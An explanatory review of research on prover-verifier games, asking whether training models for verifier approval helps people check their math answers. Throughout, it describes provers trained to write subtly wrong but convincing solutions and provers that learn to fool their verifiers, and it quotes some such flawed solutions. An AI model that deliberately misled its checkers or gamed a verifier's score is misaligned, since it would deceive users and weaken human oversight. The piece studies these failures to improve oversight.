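# Whether optimising for verifier approval improves human checkability of model answers

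## What do verifier approval and human checkability mean?

A verifier is a program or model that scores how likely an answer is to be correct, and verifier approval is that score. Developers use verifiers to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model writes answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Human checkability, which much of the literature calls legibility, is how well people can tell whether an answer is correct by reading it, with limited time and tools. Some researchers hope that training for approval by a suitable verifier will also improve checkability, which would be important if models come to write answers that people struggle to judge unaided.

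A grade-school problem shows that verifier approval and human checkability are different. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? Shawna is 9, so he is 45. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes another solution, from a model instructed to include a subtle flaw. It restates the problem accurately, then multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna's age and 15 by 5 to get 75 for her father's. Both multiplications are correct, but Shawna's age should be three times Aliya's, not five times, and a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss that error.

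The solution is wrong because the ground truth, the trusted answer, is 45. Only running the verifier will show whether it approves the solution. Most readers with a minute and a pencil could probably tell that the solution is wrong. Perhaps fewer could under the conditions of the main human test in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which allowed 45 seconds per solution and no scratch paper.

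These questions can have different answers in practice. Kirchner and colleagues list wrong solutions that received high verifier scores, including one to a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy 3 and pay $75 each. The solution gets 3.25 from the division, but the remaining steps follow correctly from that error, rounding up to 4 gallons and arriving at $100 each.

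A verifier can approve a false claim even when given the reference answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models some program code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. According to the analysis, null characters embedded in a string would make the program reserve too little memory. They can't, because the functions involved all stop reading at the same null character. The jury accepted the analysis, but a human audit and an independent expert rejected it.

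### Verifiers, rewards and training rounds

Some verifiers do little more than make a comparison. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four kinds: an exact-match test against the known answer, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, a small language model that is given the known answer and outputs yes or no, and a program that runs the submitted code against test cases. All four require someone to have supplied the right answer or the tests.

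Once trained, a learned verifier can assess solutions without reference answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one for GSM8K, their dataset of 8,500 grade-school problems. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained another model on those labels to estimate the probability that a proposed solution to a new problem was correct. The labels ignore the working, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. Kirchner and colleagues also define correctness by the final answer, but they asked their human judges to assess the validity of the whole solution, so such a solution can be correct by their definition and still fail the standard they gave the judges.

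A reward model is a learned model whose score serves as the reward in training. The textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives: they stand in for something that nobody can write down exactly. In the commonest kind, people compare two answers and the model learns to predict which one they preferred. If r(a) and r(b) are its scores for answers a and b, then

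P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier with the same formula, using correct solutions in place of preferred ones and incorrect solutions in place of rejected ones. The same method can therefore train a model to score correctness or human preference, depending on the labels.

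Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score attached. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that begins by switching a heater on and off at random and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Over many attempts, the choices that earned points become more frequent, and a sensible rule emerges. For a language model, the situation is the problem, the action is the whole written answer, and a single score arrives at the end. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers resembling the high scorers become more probable. It usually also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

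maximise E[r(x, z)] − β · KL(new model ‖ original model),

where x is the problem, z the answer, KL a measure of how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart, and β the weight of the penalty.

The verifier's score does not show why an answer received it, so training reinforces anything that raises the score, whether that is a sound derivation or a phrase the verifier happens to overrate. Optimising a proxy score past the point where the real objective stops improving is called overoptimisation.

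A verifier can be trained on the answers that fooled it. In the set-up of Kirchner and colleagues, each round begins by training the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting prover (the model that writes the answers) and the provers of earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning then optimises a prover against the new verifier. According to OpenAI, the previous round's exploit no longer works because the verifier has been trained on it, so the prover has to find another. The researchers trained the two models on separate problems throughout.

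The prover and verifier both return to their original weights at the start of every round, so the round 3 prover is not the round 2 prover with more training. Only the stock of solutions for training the verifier carries over. A trend across rounds therefore shows what happens when the same starting model is trained against verifiers that learned from different examples. The reward can also vary between experiments: it may be the verifier's score alone, a version Kirchner and colleagues call iterative Goodharting, or it may also take correctness into account.

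### Completeness and soundness

In the theory of interactive proofs, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier. The verifier can check the prover if the prover can convince it of true claims but not false ones. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to neural networks. In one of its tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover learns to send coordinates. If there is a plus, the verifier finds it at those coordinates and says yes. If there is none, the prover sends the location of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier sees that it isn't a plus and says no.

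Kirchner and colleagues adapt the requirements to written solutions. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z reaches the true answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise. Let v(x, z), between 0 and 1, be the verifier's score, and let π(x) be the solution that prover π writes. Completeness means that the prover produces correct answers and the verifier accepts them:

for every x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.

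Soundness means that the verifier rejects wrong answers, whichever prover in the same family of models wrote them:

for every prover π′ in the family and every x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness isn't worth much without soundness, or soundness without completeness. A verifier that accepts everything is complete because it never rejects a correct answer, and one that rejects everything is sound because it never accepts a wrong one, but both are useless. Soundness is harder to establish because it must hold for every prover in the family, including those nobody has trained yet. The paint solution alone shows that the verifier that scored it highly isn't sound.

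Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to this definition of completeness because it mixes the prover's ability into a property that should concern checking. Their conditional version requires v(x, π(x)) = 1 only when c(x, π(x)) = 1. A model that gets some problems wrong but writes easily checked solutions to the rest fails the 2024 definition but can pass theirs. The conditional version seems better suited to the question of whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

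Now put a person in the verifier's place. Let J(x, z) be 1 if that person, under stated limits of time and tools, accepts solution z, and 0 if they reject it. With the conditional form of completeness, the requirements become:

if c(x, π(x)) = 1 then J(x, π(x)) = 1, for every x;

if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then J(x, π′(x)) = 0, for every x and every π′ in the family.

J depends on the reader and the conditions. A mathematician with an hour and a contractor with 45 seconds have different J's for the same text, so "this solution is checkable" is shorthand for saying that a particular reader can check it under particular conditions.

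The functions c, v and J give the answers to the three questions about Shawna's father. The definitions don't relate v to J, and neither does the main theorem of Kirchner and colleagues, which is about v and doesn't involve people. The theorem shows that, in an idealised game where the prover can be any function and the verifier commits to its strategy first, reaching an equilibrium is equivalent to having completeness and soundness.

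Real verifiers satisfy these conditions only approximately. A neural network will misjudge some inputs, a real prover cannot compute every possible function, and no known training method is guaranteed to find the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues therefore relax these conditions. They want a prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions, and a low false positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted as right) on attacks produced with limited optimisation. A "more sound" verifier is then one that is harder to fool with the attacks actually tried. The conditions have to be relaxed in the same way for people, who tire, skim and guess when short of time.

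### Explanation, style and faithfulness

Explainability is one of several properties that are easy to confuse with checkability. An explanation describes how a model reached its output, whether or not the output is right, and Kirchner and colleagues note that it can be arbitrarily complex. For example, a full record of the computation that produced 75 would explain the answer but wouldn't help a person reject it in 45 seconds.

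Faithfulness asks whether the reasoning a model writes out, its chain of thought, reflects the computation that produced the answer. A reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, so a solution can be checkable and unfaithful. It can also be faithful and very hard to check. Li and colleagues argue that each property needs its own evidence. In one of their studies a monitoring model correctly picked out the answers that a hint citing an authority had changed, while seven analyses of the answering model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism, which left the faithfulness of its reasoning unverified. (The example is a modest one: a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well.)

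The word "legibility" adds to the confusion. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use it to mean whether a person can follow a model's reasoning, which they score from 0 to 4. They note that confused or mistaken reasoning can still be legible, and they leave faithfulness aside because, they say, nobody can yet measure it directly. The wrong solution that makes Shawna's father 75 is easy to follow. Their scoring would exclude it, since it covers only reasoning that led to a correct answer, but the example shows that being able to follow a solution is very different from being able to tell whether it is right.

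Lambert describes training on human preferences as largely a matter of style, but a warm, well-formatted answer can be wrong. A badly written answer can also be right, as in the sample task that Kirchner and colleagues print, where the solution includes the phrase "the pink frog is a green toad" (meaning that they weigh the same) and reaches the correct total of 260 pounds. Judges were told to be lenient about language and focus on the mathematics. Persuasive writing is a worse problem than clumsy writing because it can raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, which improves completeness at the expense of soundness.

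### Why a small model stands in for a person

The most direct way to train for human checkability would be to reward the prover based on people's verdicts, but this would require paying people to read each of the many answers used in reinforcement learning. Kirchner and colleagues instead use a small language model as the verifier, and give three reasons. First, models already help people judge other models' output, and they scale better than people alone. Second, the experimenter can choose the capability gap between prover and verifier, which is not possible with people. The verifiers in their experiments ranged from one ten-thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute to the same amount. Third, human feedback on very advanced systems will be limited, and answers that a weaker model can verify may be somewhat easier for people to verify too.

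That last reason nearly assumes what needs to be shown. The whole arrangement depends on v and J making similar mistakes, so that whatever makes a small model harder to fool also makes a person harder to fool. Both checkers are weaker than the prover, but they may not share the same weaknesses. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier could work remarkably well on a much larger model's solutions, and suspected that it often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell right from wrong. A person may not use those heuristics. A verifier also processes the whole solution, whereas the human judges were told that they might not have time to read everything.

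A study can measure how a verifier responds to answers without testing whether people can check them. Kim and Lee report that their misleading model needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but they ran no human test. Kirchner and colleagues, who did run one, found that legibility to small models seemed to carry over to people when the reward took correctness into account and the prover also practised writing misleading solutions. They called this surprising. In a pilot where the reward was the verifier's score alone, they found no significant difference in human accuracy across rounds, though they thought the pilot's design might be flawed.

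## How is human checking accuracy measured across training rounds?

Researchers measure how checkable a model's answers are by asking people to judge whether solutions are right, then comparing their verdicts with the known answers. Repeating this with solutions from each training round shows whether their accuracy improves. Kirchner and colleagues ran two such tests. The main one covered checkability training, in which one prover plays helpful and sneaky roles and the reward combines correctness with the verifier's score. The other, an earlier and much smaller pilot, covered iterative Goodharting, where the verifier's score is the only reward.

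### The main study

The researchers took solutions to test problems from several provers: the starting model, the helpful prover at the end of each round, and a comparison model trained only to get right answers, sampled at two points in its training. For each prover and problem, they tried to collect one correct and one incorrect solution. In each round, they dropped about a third of the problems because all 128 solutions were right or all 128 were wrong.

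Pairing stops people from relying on how hard a problem looks, since a hard problem appears with a right solution as often as with a wrong one. It also gives rare mistakes as much weight as common successes. If a prover solves a problem 120 times out of 128, the test includes one of its 8 failures and one of its 120 successes. The study therefore measures how well people can tell a prover's right solutions from its wrong ones, not how often the prover would mislead them in ordinary use.

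The dropped problems may differ from round to round. As a prover improves, some easy problems leave the test because it gets them right every time, and some hard ones enter because it solves them for the first time. Later rounds would then contain harder problems, which should, if anything, make an improvement in human accuracy more difficult to detect.

The checkers were 75 paid contractors, whom the paper calls trainers. The researchers assigned solutions to them at random, making sure each person saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from every prover, so no round could end up with the best checkers. A contractor pressed "Start", read a problem and a proposed solution, and had 45 seconds to click "True" or "False". Contractors didn't have to solve the problem themselves. The instructions told them to guess if time ran out and not to use scratch paper, calculators, chatbots or the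 internet.

Each contractor worked for at most four hours, a cap meant to limit learning and fatigue. Contractors were never told whether their verdicts were correct, so they couldn't learn from feedback. They were paid for completing tasks, which gave them little financial reason to be careful. The study collected 15,983 judgements, about 213 per person.

The researchers then removed four contractors whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If those four scored 50% and everyone else averaged 75%, removing them would raise the overall figure from 73.7% to 75%. The removal is unlikely to have created a trend across rounds, because each contractor judged solutions from every round. But the published accuracy may leave out people who tried hard and still couldn't check the solutions.

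### The pilot

In the pilot, 10 contractors had one minute to judge each solution. They judged solutions in order of training round over about a month, so they had more practice by the later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data.

If practice raises people's accuracy by five points over the month while the solutions become five points harder to judge, the measured accuracy stays flat. It also stays flat if the solutions become five points easier to judge and fatigue lowers accuracy by five points. Even if the solutions stay equally hard to judge, accuracy could rise from practice or fall from fatigue. Since everyone followed the same order, no later analysis can separate these effects from the effect of training.

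Three findings come only from the pilot. First, people became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions over successive rounds. Second, their accuracy did not change significantly under iterative Goodharting, which the pilot followed for three rounds with a verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover. The third finding concerns a helpful prover trained against a verifier of the same size, for which the paper plots median accuracy, although its other human results use means. The paper's abstract reports together that accuracy rose for helpful solutions and fell for sneaky ones, but only the rise comes from the main study.

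### Accuracy, errors, time and confidence

Human checking accuracy is the share of solutions that people label correctly. It combines two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that people accept, and the false negative rate is the share of right solutions that they reject. If p is the proportion of right solutions in the test, then

accuracy = p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate).

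A person who accepts 90% of right solutions and rejects 60% of wrong ones is 75% accurate when half the solutions are right (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6). When 80% are right, the same person is 84% accurate (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) without having become any more skilled. Provers often become more accurate with training, so a study that showed people an ordinary sample of solutions from each round could record a nine-point improvement in human checking that came entirely from the prover. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of someone who accepts every answer without reading it, and who is 90% accurate if the model is right 90% of the time.

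Balanced samples remove this problem by fixing p at one half. But they don't measure how far people can trust the solutions they accept, because that depends on the share of all solutions that are correct. For the same checker, 69% of accepted solutions are correct when half of all solutions are correct, and 90% are when that share is 80%.

Accuracy can also stay constant while the errors change. If the writing becomes more persuasive and our checker now accepts 95% of right solutions and 45% of wrong ones, balanced accuracy is still 75%, but more wrong solutions get through. Where a missed error is serious, the false positive rate is more informative. Kirchner and colleagues plot people's accuracy but not the two error rates separately.

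Another plot shows the average time people took to label a solution correctly. A shorter time suggests easier checking, but the average includes only correct labels, so it is useful only alongside accuracy. For example, a checker who correctly labels eight easy solutions in 20 seconds each and two hard ones in 40 seconds each averages 24 seconds. If they start getting the hard ones wrong, their average falls to 20 seconds while their accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

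Confidence is how sure a checker reports being. Measuring it would help separate understanding from luck, since someone who knows half the answers and flips a coin for the rest will score about 75%. Zhu and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5 after each verdict. The sample task from Kirchner and colleagues has only True and False buttons, with no way to rate confidence.

Checking accuracy is also hard to interpret because people may know the answer without needing the solution. In the human study by Zhu and colleagues, students judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the problem and final answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working, so the working apparently helped little. Zhu and colleagues allow for this in their own measure. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without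 the working. They then average accuracy with the working across the groups, weighting each group equally, so that 0.5 represents guessing.

Kirchner and colleagues do not describe a test in which contractors saw only the final answer, without the solution, so their absolute accuracy figures depend on both the quality of the solutions and the contractors' own arithmetic. This affects comparisons between provers less, because random assignment gives each prover checkers of similar ability.

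### How many judgements are enough?

Even with a perfect design, accuracy will differ somewhat between rounds by chance. Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that people are about 75% accurate and a study collects n independent judgements on each of two rounds. The standard error of the difference between the rounds is

√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / n).

With 200 judgements per round, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two rounds is 4.3 percentage points. To be significant at the conventional 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 8.5 points. With 4,000 judgements per round, the threshold falls to about 2 points.

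These thresholds are a little low for reliable detection. If the true difference were exactly 8.5 points, it would be significant in only about half of studies with 200 judgements per round. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference would have to be about 12 points with 200 judgements per round, or about 2.7 points with 4,000.

Real judgements aren't independent either, because some people are better at checking than others. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. Suppose ρ is 0.05 and each round has its own checkers. Then 200 judgements from ten people are equivalent to only about 103 independent ones, and the 8.5-point threshold rises to almost 12. With 4,000 judgements from 75 people, the threshold rises from 1.9 points to 3.6.

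Having the same people judge every round recovers some of this precision, because each person's results can be compared across rounds. The pilot used the same people throughout, but by the later rounds some had more practice than others. Its appendix gives the number of contractors but not the number of judgements. With ten people, a result of "no significant difference" could easily be compatible with a real gain or loss of several points.

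### What does a 45-second limit measure?

Without a time limit, most adults could probably check nearly all of these grade-school solutions, whichever prover wrote them. The limit makes the task hard enough for differences between provers to appear. It may also stand in for the situation that ultimately interests the researchers, where a model works on problems too difficult for its human checkers. But the study tested only people who were rushed, and more time would help them in a way it may not help people who don't understand the mathematics.

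The 45-second limit also makes solution length important. The comparison model trained only for correctness began to write longer solutions, working each problem in several ways, before its writing became largely unintelligible. Contractors were slower and less accurate on those solutions. Some of the drop in accuracy must come from confusing text, but some may come from contractors running out of time, and the timed test alone can't separate the two causes.

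Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check solutions to problems from the same grade-school dataset in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Those who read ordinary text detected 73.5% of errors and took 64.7 seconds on average, about 20 seconds more than Kirchner and colleagues allowed. Those who saw the reasoning as an interactive diagram detected 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds. Checkability therefore depends on how a solution is displayed as well as on what the model wrote.

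The 73.5% isn't comparable with an accuracy figure from the main study. Zhou and colleagues also asked people to find the faulty step, which is harder than marking a solution "False". Their pool contained 450 solutions with deliberately inserted errors and only 50 correct ones, so a general tendency to suspect errors would have helped.

Zhu and colleagues allowed much more time. Their 19 undergraduates, who had passed a screening test, checked competition-style mathematics problems. A warning appeared after three minutes on each item, and the system moved on after four. As in the earlier study, the students couldn't use scratch paper or other tools, but their pay depended partly on their accuracy. They took 27 minutes on average for 17 items, or about a minute and a half per item, including the time spent on ratings.

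Neither study gave people the same solutions under different time limits, which is how to test whether a trend at 45 seconds would hold at ten minutes. With more time, people might find a subtle error that everyone had missed, or they might solve the problem themselves, in which case the quality of the written solution would hardly matter. An expert might do either in 45 seconds. Kirchner and colleagues describe accuracy under a time limit as "only one of many ways to measure human legibility", and their results are best read as applying to non-specialists in a hurry.

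### Can a model rate checkability instead?

A developer who wants to check every training round may want to use a language model's ratings. Several recent papers test such ratings, but most compare them with something other than people's ability to catch errors.

Emmons and colleagues tested their 0-to-4 legibility rater on a chemistry solution that they had corrupted by hand in stages, until only random characters were left. They also corrupted text automatically, for example by encoding it or translating it into a made-up language. The scores fell as intended. The five reasoning models they then rated all scored above 97% of the maximum for legibility. Such a rating can show if a model's reasoning turns into gibberish, but scores this close to the maximum leave little room to detect a change from one round to the next.

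Model ratings seem to capture how readable people find a text. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared them with human ratings on five datasets and found rank correlations with strengths of about 0.43 to 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. For a traditional formula, the Automatic Readability Index, the range was 0.07 to 0.56. However, a wrong solution can be very readable.

Model judges may also favour the kind of writing that models produce. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) used six models to rate the readability of every abstract from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, between 1987 and 2024. Ratings from all six were flat or improved gently, with a marked rise after 2022, when AI writing assistants became available. Traditional readability formulas showed a sustained decline over the same period. The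 formulas, rather than the models, could be wrong, and the paper recommends combining several measures with calibrated human judgements. If model judges do overrate fluent prose, their ratings could rise across training rounds just because the prover became more fluent.

Tidy presentation can be misleading for the same reason. Kim and Lee observed that their model's solutions became shorter and more structured as training went on. Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of change directly by having a model rewrite grade-school solutions as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or in simpler language. All three styles lowered the checkability score for each of the three models that wrote the original solutions. Simpler language lowered it most, by 0.058 to 0.080. The raters were models, so people might have responded differently.

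Another approach is to measure how useful a solution is to a weaker model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models longer and longer opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they reached the right answer. On competition mathematics, weak models could more reliably check the reasoning of stronger models that scored well on this measure. Scores had a correlation of up to 0.90 with the share of flagged solutions that were really wrong. On graduate-level science questions, a correlation of 0.77 fell to −0.09 once the researchers allowed for length, so the measure doesn't reliably predict checking even when the checker is a model. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked the facts they needed, and acknowledge that legibility for models may differ from legibility for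 people.

The most relevant validation is the human study by Zhu and colleagues, because both the students and the models had to judge whether answers were right. The study measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. When the working was visible, the average κ between three models and the students was 0.50. When only the final answer was visible, the average was 0.065, but it rose to 0.48 if the models could reason before answering. Zhu and colleagues conclude that model raters approximate people when their capability is matched.

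These numbers may be less encouraging than they look, because two checkers who are both usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated. When half the answers are right and each checker errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers, unrelated mistakes produce a κ of (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a and b are the checkers' accuracies. The table compares this with the published values.

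| What the models saw | Model accuracy | Student accuracy | Published κ | κ if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| Answer only, with time to reason | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.481 | 0.470 |
| Answer and working | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.501 | 0.430 |
| Answer and working, with time to reason | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.488 | 0.504 |

The published values are close to those expected if models and people made unrelated mistakes, so they provide little evidence that both misjudge the same solutions. The calculation is rough, and 40 test items are too few to settle the matter. A model rater could match people's average accuracy and still miss errors that people catch, or catch errors that they miss. This would be a particular problem for solutions optimised against a model verifier, because the rater might miss the same errors as the verifier.

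## Does training for verifier approval alone help people check answers?

So far there is no good evidence that training for verifier approval alone helps people check answers. In iterative Goodharting, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score. The verifier generally became harder to fool from round to round, but the ten contractors in the pilot didn't become significantly more accurate at judging the prover's solutions. The pilot had design flaws, and the researchers' choice of verifier and solutions made it a weak test, so the result doesn't show that approval-only training fails to help people.

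The name refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The researchers use the scheme as a baseline because ordinary training on human preferences also optimises a model directly for a reward model's score.

### How one round works

The reward for a solution z to a problem x is

R(z | x) = V(x, z),

where V is the verifier's raw score, which can be any number and not only one between 0 and 1. Suppose the verifier gives 1.2 to a solution that correctly makes Shawna's father 45, and 1.5 to one that makes him 75. Training then favours the wrong solution. The prover has no helpful or sneaky role to play, and ground truth reaches it only through what the verifier has learned.

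Each round begins by training the verifier. In round 0, the starting prover writes solutions to the verifier's half of the training problems, which come from GSM8K and from another 100,000 that the researchers generated with ChatGPT. The verifier trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions, using the same comparison formula as a reward model. That formula uses only the difference between two scores, so all the scores for a problem could drift up or down together without affecting the result. The researchers add a small penalty on the square of each score to keep the scores centred near zero.

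The prover then trains on the other half of the problems with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Training stops when the prover's accuracy on its training problems, averaged over the latest 80 steps, falls below 20%.

The researchers let the prover collapse like this because they want its successful exploits. From checkpoints, the copies of the prover saved during the run, they sample equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to the verifier's problems. They add these to the verifier's training data for the next round, which starts with both models reset to their original weights. The number of solutions per problem stays constant, so the new solutions replace some of the old ones.

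The prover's reward doesn't depend on correctness, but the researchers still need known answers to label the verifier's data, balance right and wrong solutions, and notice when the prover has collapsed. A developer without known answers couldn't run iterative Goodharting in this form.

The theorem connecting equilibrium with completeness and soundness also doesn't cover the reward used in iterative Goodharting. The theorem assumes that a helpful prover always earns more for a right solution than for a wrong one, whatever the verifier's scores. But this reward is the same for right and wrong solutions with the same score.

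If a verifier scores every solution 0, the prover gets no more reward for correct solutions than for wrong ones, so it may write only wrong ones. The verifier then classifies them all correctly, and neither model can improve its result by changing alone. Yet the prover is useless, and the verifier would reject a correct solution. If correct solutions earned more reward, the prover would write them, and the verifier's zeros would become mistakes. Training on balanced data prevents this particular failure in a real verifier, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

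### The verifier improved, but unevenly

Kirchner and colleagues counted the training steps the prover needed before it overoptimised and its accuracy collapsed. The count generally rose over successive rounds, for verifiers pretrained with anywhere from a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to the same amount. With some verifiers, the prover eventually trained for 8,000 steps without collapsing. The researchers call this perfect robustness to this kind of optimisation, though longer training might still have caused a collapse.

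Larger verifiers needed fewer rounds to reach that point, up to a hundredth of the prover's size. Larger verifiers also let the prover reach a higher peak accuracy. Medium-sized verifiers, between three thousandths and a hundredth of the prover's size, gained most from repeated rounds. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size or smaller gained less, as did a verifier as large as the prover. The researchers also report that the trend towards later collapse weakened somewhat at a thousandth of the prover's size.

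They tuned the mixture of solutions from different rounds at only one verifier size, again a thousandth of the prover's. An unsuitable mixture might therefore have limited performance at some of the other sizes. This explains the degradation at a thousandth less well, since the mixture was tuned at that size.

Another test was balanced best-of-n selection, in which the researchers took n solutions to a problem, half of them right and half wrong, and recorded how often the solution the verifier rated highest was right. A verifier that chose at random would be right half the time. The test gets harder as n grows because a single overrated wrong solution can beat all the right ones. For example, if a verifier badly overrates one wrong solution in 50, a set with one wrong solution will include an overrated one only 2% of the time, while a set with 100 wrong solutions will include at least one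 about 87% of the time.

Verifiers 0.3% of the prover's size selected solutions more accurately in later rounds. But each verifier chose among solutions from the same round's prover, so both models changed between rounds. The result therefore doesn't show whether the later verifiers were better judges or the later provers' wrong solutions were easier to tell from their right ones.

The researchers also attacked the verifiers with provers rewarded specifically for wrong, convincing solutions. They counted the steps until at least 95% of an attacker's solutions were wrong and scored as highly as the original prover's. The count rose over the rounds in some cases but not in others. These verifiers had trained on the exploits of only one kind of prover, and learning to resist those didn't reliably protect them from other exploits.

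### What the contractors' verdicts can tell us

In the human test, the contractors judged test-problem solutions from the provers as they stood at the end of rounds 0, 1 and 2. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that the training makes verifiers more sound to some extent, but that "we do not have enough evidence showing that it improves human legibility". This is a weaker claim than that people's accuracy stayed the same. OpenAI's public summary doesn't mention the experiment.

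The verifier in the human test was about a thousandth of the prover's size. The table compares this with the researchers' other tests of iterative Goodharting.

| Verifier size relative to prover | Gain in resistance to the approval-only prover | Further tests at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Smaller | None reported |
| 1/1,000 | Smaller, with some degradation | Other attacks; human accuracy |
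| 3/1,000 | Among the largest | Other attacks; balanced best-of-n |
| 1/100 | Among the largest | None reported |
| Equal | Smaller | None reported |

Testing whether a better verifier leads to solutions that people can check more easily requires a verifier that clearly improves. The verifier in the human test improved relatively little, and nobody tested people at the sizes where training worked best. The flat human result could therefore mean that improving the verifier doesn't help people check solutions, or that the improvement was too small to help. The pilot can't distinguish these explanations, so it leaves open whether a larger verifier would improve the method.

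The size of the human sample is another problem. The researchers don't report the number of judgements, how many different solutions the contractors saw, or which significance test they used. We can still work out how informative a null result would be under assumed numbers.

In the earlier hypothetical case, there are 200 independent judgements per round and people start at 75% accuracy. If training raised their accuracy by 5 points, a comparison between two rounds would still fail to reach significance about 79% of the time, compared with 95% if training had no effect. After a non-significant result, someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should be only about 55% confident that training had no effect.

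If training had a large effect, such as lowering accuracy by 15 points, the same comparison would fail to reach significance only about 10% of the time. Someone who initially thought that drop and no effect equally likely should therefore be about 90% confident in no effect after a non-significant result. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model optimised only for correctness as on solutions from less optimised models. A pilot with 200 judgements per round would probably have detected a change that big.

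These calculations leave out practice and fatigue, which could have hidden a large change in checkability as easily as a small one.

The same contractors became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, which offers a partial check on this because it shows that the pilot could detect a change. If the same practice and fatigue affected both sets of judgements, comparing the two trends would remove some of the distortion, and approval-only training would look less damaging than deliberate training to mislead. But Kirchner and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and they don't say whether contractors judged the two sets side by side or at different times during the month.

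### People saw the prover after its collapse

The contractors judged solutions from the ends of rounds. A round normally ends because the prover's accuracy has fallen below 0.2, so they were almost certainly checking a prover that had already learned to fool its verifier. No developer would release that version. A developer with some known answers would stop training near the prover's peak accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues report no human test of a checkpoint from that stage, and solutions from such a checkpoint might be easier or harder to check than the starting model's.

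Because the contractors see solutions from the ends of rounds, a comparison between rounds compares successful exploits against weaker and stronger verifiers. The round 2 verifier may be much harder to beat than the round 0 verifier, but in both cases the solutions come from a prover that has beaten it. It isn't obvious that exploits should become easier for people to spot as the verifier improves.

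One of the paper's examples of a wrong solution with a high verifier score shows why. It comes from a late step of round 0, apparently from the scheme with a sneaky prover. John has three hours for three exams and spends 45 minutes on the first and twice as long on the second, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. According to the solution, 45 and 90 make 110, three hours make 150 minutes, and 150 minus 110 is 33. Most people would quickly reject this, so they gain nothing if the next verifier learns to reject it too.

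Suppose the prover then finds a wrong solution with only one error, hidden in an otherwise sensible argument. The verifier has improved, in that the prover had to give up the crude exploit, but people may be worse at catching the new one. The prover's right solutions might also become clearer. These two changes could cancel out in people's overall accuracy, so detecting them requires separate error rates for right and wrong solutions.

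The researchers also don't say whether the pilot balanced right and wrong solutions, as the main study did. If it didn't, the share of wrong solutions would probably still be similar in every round because the stopping rule is the same, so a false trend is less likely. But with a prover that is wrong 80% of the time, accuracy would mostly measure how readily people reject wrong solutions.

The written results compare the trained provers only with one another. Even the round 0 prover has had a full run of approval-only training before the contractors see its solutions. If that first run made solutions much harder or much easier to check, and later runs made no further difference, accuracy would be flat across rounds 0 to 2. A comparison with the starting model, in random order, would show whether approval-only training helps or harms checking.

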